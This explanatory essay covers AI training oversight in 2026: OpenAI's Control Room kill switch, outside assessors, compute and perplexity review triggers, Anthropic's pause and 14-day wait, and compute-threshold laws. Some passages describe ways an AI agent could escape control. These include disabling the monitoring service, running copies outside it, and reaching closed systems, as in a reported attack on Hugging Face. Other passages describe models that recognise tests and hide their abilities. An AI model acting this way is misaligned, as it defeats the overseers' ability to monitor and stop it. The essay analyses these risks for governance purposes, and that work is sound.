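The September run may have been much smaller, but the proportions would be the same. OpenAI is trying to cut the technical delay to zero, but that would save little compared with a faster decision. According to The Insider, the monitor can send the instruction itself. This could remove most of the human delay if OpenAI lets the monitor act on serious alerts without waiting for a person.

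If Control Room fails, the inference engines refuse all requests until it recovers. The Insider reported in November that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. The rule makes outages more disruptive, but without it an agent could escape control by disabling the service. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, because Control Room could not control a copy of a model on an engine that never contacts it.

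CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that Control Room stops model output, while the rest of the job can continue. This should soon halt progress in an RL run, because training needs a steady supply of new attempts. Pre-training doesn't depend on generating output, so a developer would have to stop it another way, such as by cancelling the job in the scheduler.

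Control Room enforces authorization, but the published descriptions mention no cap on how much compute an approved job may use. OpenAI could presumably add one by counting each job's tokens or GPU-hours and refusing requests once the job has used its budget. Like Slurm's project labels, though, Control Room cannot by itself show that a job still matches its safety case.

According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published an independent test of the 35-second limit, or figures on how often staff have used the system and how many stops were false alarms. The design is plausible, but no public test has shown how reliable it would be during a serious incident.

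### Stages defined by access

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In research, it works in isolated environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and it may have access to company code and messages. In external deployment, it is available to customers.

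These stages limit what a model can reach, and a model could use an enormous amount of compute without leaving the first stage. Limiting access seems a better choice than a compute cap for the incidents of 2026, because the damage came from agents reaching systems that should have been closed to them. It protects less against a model that becomes dangerous during a long training run and then finds another gap in those limits. OpenAI tries to find such gaps first by having teams of its strongest models attack the research environment.

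OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves unclear whether every important run reaches either body. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can reject, and the board committee oversees the result. A reviewer's veto would be much weaker if leadership could overrule it in the same way.

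### Outside assessors

Outsiders have confirmed little about the pauses themselves. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a report on the Hugging Face incident. But the figures for the length of the pauses, the GPU allocations, the cost of monitoring and the speed of Control Room all come from OpenAI. Its finding that the restrictions mostly moved compute elsewhere is more credible than a claim of success would be, because OpenAI had little reason to invent it.

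In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match a commitment by its competitor Anthropic to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms on his AI blog, thezvi.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
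| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will see material that outsiders rarely get. METR can sample saved versions of the model from different points in the run, the model's attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within the agreed scope. Its review could reveal whether OpenAI's monitors missed something and could inform the next safety case. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings and explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

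Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may speak to. Apollo can use what employees say in its reports only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

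Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms, which they said make it easy for the company to hide unwelcome information. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, so they know the process well. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised far more. The three are, however, in a dispute with OpenAI, which reportedly fired them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration.

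OpenAI replies that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that no standard yet exists for embedded assessments. Confidentiality is a good reason to protect training methods and model weights, but a weaker reason to keep assessors from checking whether the approval process works, because the records they would need don't have to reveal how OpenAI trains its models. With access to Control Room's records and the GPU accounts, an assessor could compare each run's start with the date of its approval, see which jobs continued during a pause, and count the vetoes and emergency stops.

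## What triggers the next review in company policies

OpenAI imposed its training holds of 2026 after something went wrong or a test result caused alarm. A company can instead decide in advance what will trigger a review. It might test a model whenever its training has used several times as much compute as the last model tested. It might also review its models at regular intervals, such as every three months, or when a model reaches a measured capability, such as a certain success rate at finding security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted compute-based rules in 2023 and have since replaced them.

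### Every doubling or every fourfold increase

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* that December. Both companies promised to test for dangerous abilities as they trained larger models. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, even if that fell in the middle of a training run. The number of reviews depends on the total increase and the size of the step:

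reviews = log(total increase) / log(step), rounded down

A 64-fold increase brings six reviews under the doubling rule, because 2⁶ = 64, and three under the fourfold rule, because 4³ = 64.

If training proceeds at a steady pace, the reviews get further apart as the run goes on. Suppose a run lasts 96 days and ends with 64 times the effective compute of the last model tested. Under the doubling rule, the reviews fall on days 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96. Under the fourfold rule, they fall on days 6, 24 and 96. The last gap between reviews is therefore 48 days under the doubling rule and 72 under the fourfold rule, and it comes when the model is at its most capable.

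Effective compute is also harder to count than FLOP. If a developer uses 16 times as many FLOP and its methods have become four times as efficient, effective compute has grown 64-fold. A meter on the chips would show only the factor of 16, which would trigger four reviews under the doubling rule instead of six. The developer has to estimate the efficiency gain, and outsiders rarely know enough about its methods to check the estimate. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested using measures such as cross-entropy loss, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would directly limit much the same score.

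A finished model can also improve with very little further training, for example when a developer gives it better tools. Anthropic therefore promised to test every three months as well, and OpenAI promised to test after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

### An ability that appears between reviews

Under both rules, a model may acquire a dangerous ability just after passing a test. A company can guard against this by setting the test's threshold well below the dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed to set the threshold so that a model that had just reached it would need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous.

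The margin has to be larger than the step between tests. Suppose a model trained with 100 units of effective compute falls just short of the alarm. Under the fourfold rule, the next test comes at 400 units. That is soon enough if the margin is sixfold, since the danger begins at about 600 units, but too late if the margin is threefold, since the danger would begin at 300.

This works only if the company can estimate how much compute separates the warning sign from the danger, and some abilities appear abruptly. Suppose a network attack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that completes each step 80% of the time completes the whole attack about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Testing individual steps would show steady improvement and give the company more time to react than testing only complete attacks, which would show a sudden jump.

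### What became of the two rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has no doubling rule and instead applies to new or updated deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold not covered by existing safeguards. These include models for public release and significant agents that only employees use. The change makes sense for a small but unusually capable model, which might never have set off a compute trigger. But someone now has to suspect a model is dangerous before the full process begins, whereas a doubling of compute would have forced a test even if nobody was worried.

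Anthropic changed its rule more gradually. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. Version 3.0 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced both triggers with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and a public roadmap of its safety goals.

The same revision dropped Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Training could therefore continue even if a review found the safeguards inadequate. Dropping the pledge matters more than changing the trigger, because a trigger only guarantees a review.

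### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

Later that year, Anthropic nevertheless paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An RL environment is a setting, such as a simulated computer, in which a model attempts its training tasks. Anthropic chose what to pause based on risk, not on how much compute it used.

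A larger decision followed on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to manage its risks. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to first improve alignment and protect the model's weights better against theft. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime.

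Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work is useful, but readers can't tell from the number alone how serious the issues were or how many remain. Without a stated standard for starting the run, an outsider could not tell in January whether Anthropic had met its goal or had decided it could not wait any longer.

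The delay itself is also hard to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when the run begins. The best evidence is Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, which already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to a new base model. A false statement there would expose the company to legal action, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, though outsiders still have only its word for the exact dates.

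Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic kept shipping products, including two new models on 9 November, and had held back an earlier model, Mythos, for four months. Both can be right, because delaying pre-training doesn't reduce current sales but does make the next generation of products late. If Anthropic's lead was as small as Amodei suggests, its February policy apparently didn't require the delay, so the decision showed more restraint but is a less reliable precedent.

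Anthropic also announced a trial 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people but may soon be able to. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

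The wait works as a speed limit. If each model has to wait before helping to build the next, the longest possible chain of improvements in a year is:

generations per year < 365 / waiting period in days

A 14-day wait allows at most 26 model generations a year. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law would allow four to six. If a company produces a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by half to three-quarters. The real delays would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model. But if AI shortened the cycle to one month, even a 14-day wait could lengthen it by nearly half. A fixed wait therefore slows development proportionally more as development speeds up, which is what its designers want.

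The weakness is that the 14 days end even if no one has learned anything. Testers can examine the model during that time, but the announced rule doesn't require them to reach a decision before the model is used to develop its successor. The rule would be closer to a stage review if the model couldn't be used for capability research until someone had signed off on the test results.

Alignment, security and safety research are exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. The boundary is unclear because a researcher who uses the new model to find bugs in a training program may be making the next model both safer and more capable. An evaluator inside the company could inspect the model's usage records from the two-week wait and question doubtful cases. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like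 access they promised, so it is uncertain whether an independent evaluator could do this.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The essay argues for limits on how far superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

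OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and researchers usually report its logarithm, which is the same as cross-entropy loss:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. The table gives OpenAI's values as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports them, together with a range that Pachocki expects future models to reach. The middle column converts each score to a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

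| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Regular solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

A developer can measure perplexity throughout pre-training, so it could stop a run before the model crossed a limit. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity also reflects better methods. Chinchilla and Gopher used the same compute, but Chinchilla predicted text better, so a perplexity limit could have distinguished them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

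### Problems with perplexity as a shared limit

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average score per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 760, but the first company's software divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the second's divides it into 1,100. The first model would score 0.76 and the second 0.69, so the second would appear to have reached the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

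Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need to use the same text. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its internal code that it kept out of training. Outsiders therefore cannot verify them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. An independent body could run every company's base model on a single secret sample, which seems practical if the companies give it access. The sample would have to stay secret because a model that had trained on it would score too well.

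Perplexity also doesn't reflect much of the progress made after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges, in a list of weaknesses reproduced by Mint's *Explained*, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might not have triggered a review for most of that progress.

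Part of that flat stretch may come from a change in how text was split into tokens. After GPT-4, OpenAI adopted a larger token vocabulary, which tends to divide text into fewer pieces and so raises the score per token. If the company didn't correct for this, its later models were better at prediction than the chart suggests. But the basic objection would remain, because the large run that OpenAI held back in August 2026 was an RL run, and a limit on the base model's perplexity would not have applied to it.

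It is also unknown how low the score can go. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.91 would cover about a fifth of the remaining distance, while one from 0.76 to 0.68 would cover half. If it were 0.40, the same two improvements would cover 14% and 22%. Whoever set the thresholds would have to space them without knowing the floor.

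The relationship between a score and particular abilities is even less certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. The table above can help explain what has already happened, but it is weak evidence of what a model at 0.70 will be able to do. Google DeepMind researchers also caution that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

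Pachocki set no first limit and no date. He suggested that developers might have to invent a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning, before crossing the first limit. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify how to measure success or who would verify it. The proposed metric is a promising way to measure progress in pre-training, but developers could not yet use it to decide whether a particular run may go ahead.

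### Verification and risk

A deadline for publishing a report is the easiest trigger to verify, because anyone can see whether a Risk Report is late. A private waiting period is much harder to verify, because an outsider would need records of how the company used the model. Raw compute falls between the two, because a large training run leaves traces in GPU accounts and electricity use that an auditor can compare with the company's claims. Effective compute is harder to verify than raw compute because it depends on the company's own estimates.

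A measured capability tracks risk best because it concerns what the model can do. The fine-tuning run on hacking described earlier would need about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would add less than 0.001% to the compute of a model like Chinchilla. That is far too little to trigger a review under either of the 2023 rules. A quarterly review might come weeks after the run had finished, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text would probably hardly change. Of these measures, only a test of the model's hacking ability would be likely to reveal the difference.

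But capability tests are also the easiest to get wrong. Testers may fail to draw out an ability that a determined user would find, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing them. A model that recognises a test might behave differently or hide what it can do. It still cannot reduce the GPU-hours the scheduler has already recorded, so a compute trigger remains useful when test results become less reliable.

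Compute and time are therefore best used to set a deadline for the next test, and the result should determine whether the work continues. The 2023 policies had roughly this structure, and the companies could restore it and keep their newer capability thresholds. For example, a company could test after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first, and also after any fine-tuning on a hazardous subject.

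## Laws that use compute thresholds

A compute cap stops a run at a certain size, while a legal compute threshold lets the run continue but gives its developer new duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the largest AI models, and none of these laws requires developers to get government permission before training. California's legislature came somewhat closer in 2024 with a bill that set duties before training began. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, proposing that governments be able to block training.

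### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", one that could affect the EU as a whole, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so by the formula given earlier it is well above the line:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their compute long in advance, so the notice may be due before the training run has finished. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

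The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

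These duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and the act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A model that a company uses only in its own experiments may therefore not be covered, however large it is. This is a serious gap in research oversight. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model.

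### The American reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that threshold, including planned runs, and to share their safety test results. At the H100 rate used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or roughly a month on 100,000 GPUs.

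The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10²³, a thousand times lower than the general one. This was a crude way to allow for subject matter, but it reflected the risk that a fairly small model could be dangerous in biology. The order also required owners of very large clusters to report each cluster's location and amount of compute.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The order had required reports but not permission, and it was in effect for 15 months.

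### Duties before training in California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Both conditions had to hold. For a run exactly at the FLOP line:

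cost ≈ 70 million GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

At $2 an hour, the run would cost $140 million, and any larger run would fall under the bill. At $1 an hour, it would cost $70 million, and a developer could use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the bill applied. The dollar condition would have kept the bill from covering ordinary models as compute got cheaper. A state agency would also have reset the FLOP figure every year from 2027.

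Before starting to train a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to set out tests for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to describe the conditions for shutting everything down, including the training run. All of this would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check the developer's compliance. OpenAI published no shutdown conditions for the run it held back in August 2026.

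The developer would have published a redacted protocol and sent a copy to the state's Attorney General, who could demand the full text. But the bill didn't require the Attorney General to approve or read the protocol before training started. The developer's first signed statement of compliance was due within 30 days after it began using the model for something other than training and testing.

Under the strictest rule, which applied at that point, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or use it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. The rule covered internal use, so a developer that wanted its new model to write code for a successor would have had to assess the new model first. Anthropic's 14-day wait limits much the same activity, but the limit is based on time rather than on a finding about risk.

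The developer would have made that finding itself, although from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The Attorney General could have sued to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a $140 million run, those maximums would have been $14 million and $42 million.

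### What cluster operators would have had to do

SB 1047 also imposed duties on operators of computing clusters, which it defined as sets of machines on a very fast network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their usual training precision, or about 50,000 when counting simpler 8-bit operations.

When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for. The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to repeat these checks each time the customer returned for another large run. The operator had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

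This part of the bill comes closest to a compute authorization, because someone other than the developer would have asked about the purpose of a run and had the means to stop it. However, the operator would not have had to refuse anyone or ask whether the customer had written its safety protocol. An additional rule requiring the operator to see proof of a filed protocol before opening the cluster would have made access to compute depend on filing one. A signed token from the Attorney General's office could have served as proof.

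The definition would also have let a developer avoid the operator's check by using a smaller cluster for longer. A cluster of 20,000 H100s falls well below 10²⁰ operations a second but could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. The developer would still have had its own duties, but the company renting out the machines would have had none. The maximum penalty for an operator's first violation was $50,000, less than 0.04% of the rent on a $140 million run.

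### The transparency laws that followed

Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He warned that it could create a false sense of security while smaller models posed equally serious risks. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, but it kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject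 to all of these duties. The EU could fine a company of that size 3% of its annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported all three.

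| Law | What it covers | Before or during training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Models above 10²⁶, or 10²³ in biology | Report planned and current runs | Report test results |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10²⁶ that cost over $100 million | Secure the model, prepare for shutdown, write a protocol | Assess the model before use, hire an auditor, report incidents in 72 hours |
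| SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶, with most duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework | Publish a report with each model, report incidents in 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ from developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents in 72 hours |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state and international rules up to June 2026. It found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resemble what companies already do had become law. A law that mirrors existing practice is easy to pass and makes it harder for a company to abandon that practice later, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but it is unlikely to stop an experiment that the company wants to run.

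### Whether compute is a good legal trigger

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny. It correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. But they consider it a poor measure of risk, so they would use it to trigger notifications and tests, then base the developer's further obligations on the test results.

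Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), doubts that compute thresholds catch the right models. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that fixed thresholds rely on predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Smaller models keep outperforming larger ones, as Chinchilla did Gopher, and finished models can improve without further training. If governments do use thresholds, she recommends updating them as the field changes and combining compute with other indicators of risk.

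Both are partly right, because a filter can fail in two ways. Heim and Koessler's argument works well when the filter flags a harmless model, since most of these laws then require only some paperwork and testing, and the tests can show that the model is harmless. Hooker's objection has no good answer when the filter misses a dangerous model, because then nobody runs the tests. For example, the fine-tuning run on hacking described earlier falls short of 10²⁶ FLOP by a factor of 24 million, and the 70-billion-parameter model it starts from is far below every threshold in the table except the one for biology.

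Before training starts, planned compute is one of the few things a regulator can use to assess a model, because the company has already budgeted for it and nobody can test the model's abilities yet. But the thresholds separate models less well than they used to. The largest runs now pass 10²⁵ FLOP within days, so a regulator can use the European threshold to tell that a company is training a large model, but not which of its large models to worry about.

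### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that build AI models instead of individual models. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute. US law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their risky products change faster than regulators can list them.

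They point out that modern AI systems often combine several models with other software, so the compute used for any one model is a weaker guide to what the system can do. Some risks also come from what happens inside a company rather than from a particular model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or the company might fail to protect a training method that would let anyone build a dangerous model cheaply. A rule about the company's procedures can cover both risks.

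A rule based on annual spending would suit research oversight better than a threshold for each model. Suppose a large AI company, a start-up and a university group each fine-tune the same model on hacking, using the same amount of compute. A model threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers none of them. The spending rule applies to the large company, whose internal review would have to cover small experiments as well as large ones. It still misses the start-up and the university group, which may have weaker security and fewer people whose job is to object. Universities would need another trigger, such as the questions about subject matter suggested earlier for compute applications.

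SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine compute and revenue thresholds, using compute to determine which models are covered and revenue to determine which companies face the full requirements. Small companies face fewer requirements on the assumption that a developer with little revenue can't afford to train a dangerous model, but that assumption weakens as training gets cheaper.

### The federal order of June 2026

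In June 2026, the Trump administration took a cautious step towards a federal role with an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order sets up a voluntary process in which developers may give federal agencies access to advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Holland & Knight, 2026). Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines.

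Section 3(c) of Trump's AI cybersecurity order, reproduced in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause mentions developing models as well as releasing them, so it covers training too. It establishes only that section 3 creates no power to license, and Congress could still create one. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* therefore overstates the clause's effect by describing it as forbidding the FDA approach.

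### Anthropic's proposals of June and November

In the same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed mandatory testing for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An approved third party would test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a release that posed unacceptable risks in any of these areas.

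Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. The penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). This would avoid a weakness of SB 1047, which tied fines to the cost of one training run. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. By September, though, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

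A draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The June framework dealt with release, so a company could have trained a hazardous model and used it internally without giving the government a reason to step in. Amodei's essay of 30 November addresses this, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of its five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. The authorities could block any of these steps through a clear procedure if the risk was unacceptable. They could also extend the proposed 60-to-90-day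 wait before a model helps to build its successor.

The fifth principle would let regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels if the models' safeguards are inadequate, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* also reports. Anthropic had acknowledged in its June framework that a capability threshold might become necessary as the compute needed for a dangerous model fell. To apply such a threshold to a new training run, a regulator would need evidence from earlier models, as in a safety case for training, or tests during the run on saved versions of the model.

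A power to block is also weaker than a licence because a run can start without approval and continue until an official stops it. A slow or understaffed agency therefore in effect approves runs by not acting. Suppose the agency takes three weeks to read a risk assessment, and the company starts training on 100,000 GPUs on the day it files. At the rate used earlier, the run would have used about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time the agency finished. A short mandatory wait between the assessment and the run would give the agency time to review it first, without a full licensing system.

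Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. According to Mowshowitz, he opposes letting federal law broadly override state law (preemption). Preemption would do more harm than good if a weak federal statute replaced stronger state ones.

Any such law will be hard to pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing than the White House to regulate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone is present. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

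### The Institute for Progress's narrower plan

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are less sure that the government should slow AI development at all. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they look for measures worth taking even if AI never automates its own research. They want each measure to cost little, target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

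Their recommendations therefore focus on information and preparation. Companies would voluntarily share what they know about the science of AI progress, while the law would require them to disclose information about risk management and incidents. Fist and colleagues point to two bills that cover activity inside companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an unreleased model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up AI research.

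If slowing down became necessary, they would first define the level of automated research that poses a severe risk. Companies that passed that level would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra suggest that much of the compute may move to other capable models unless someone checks where it goes.

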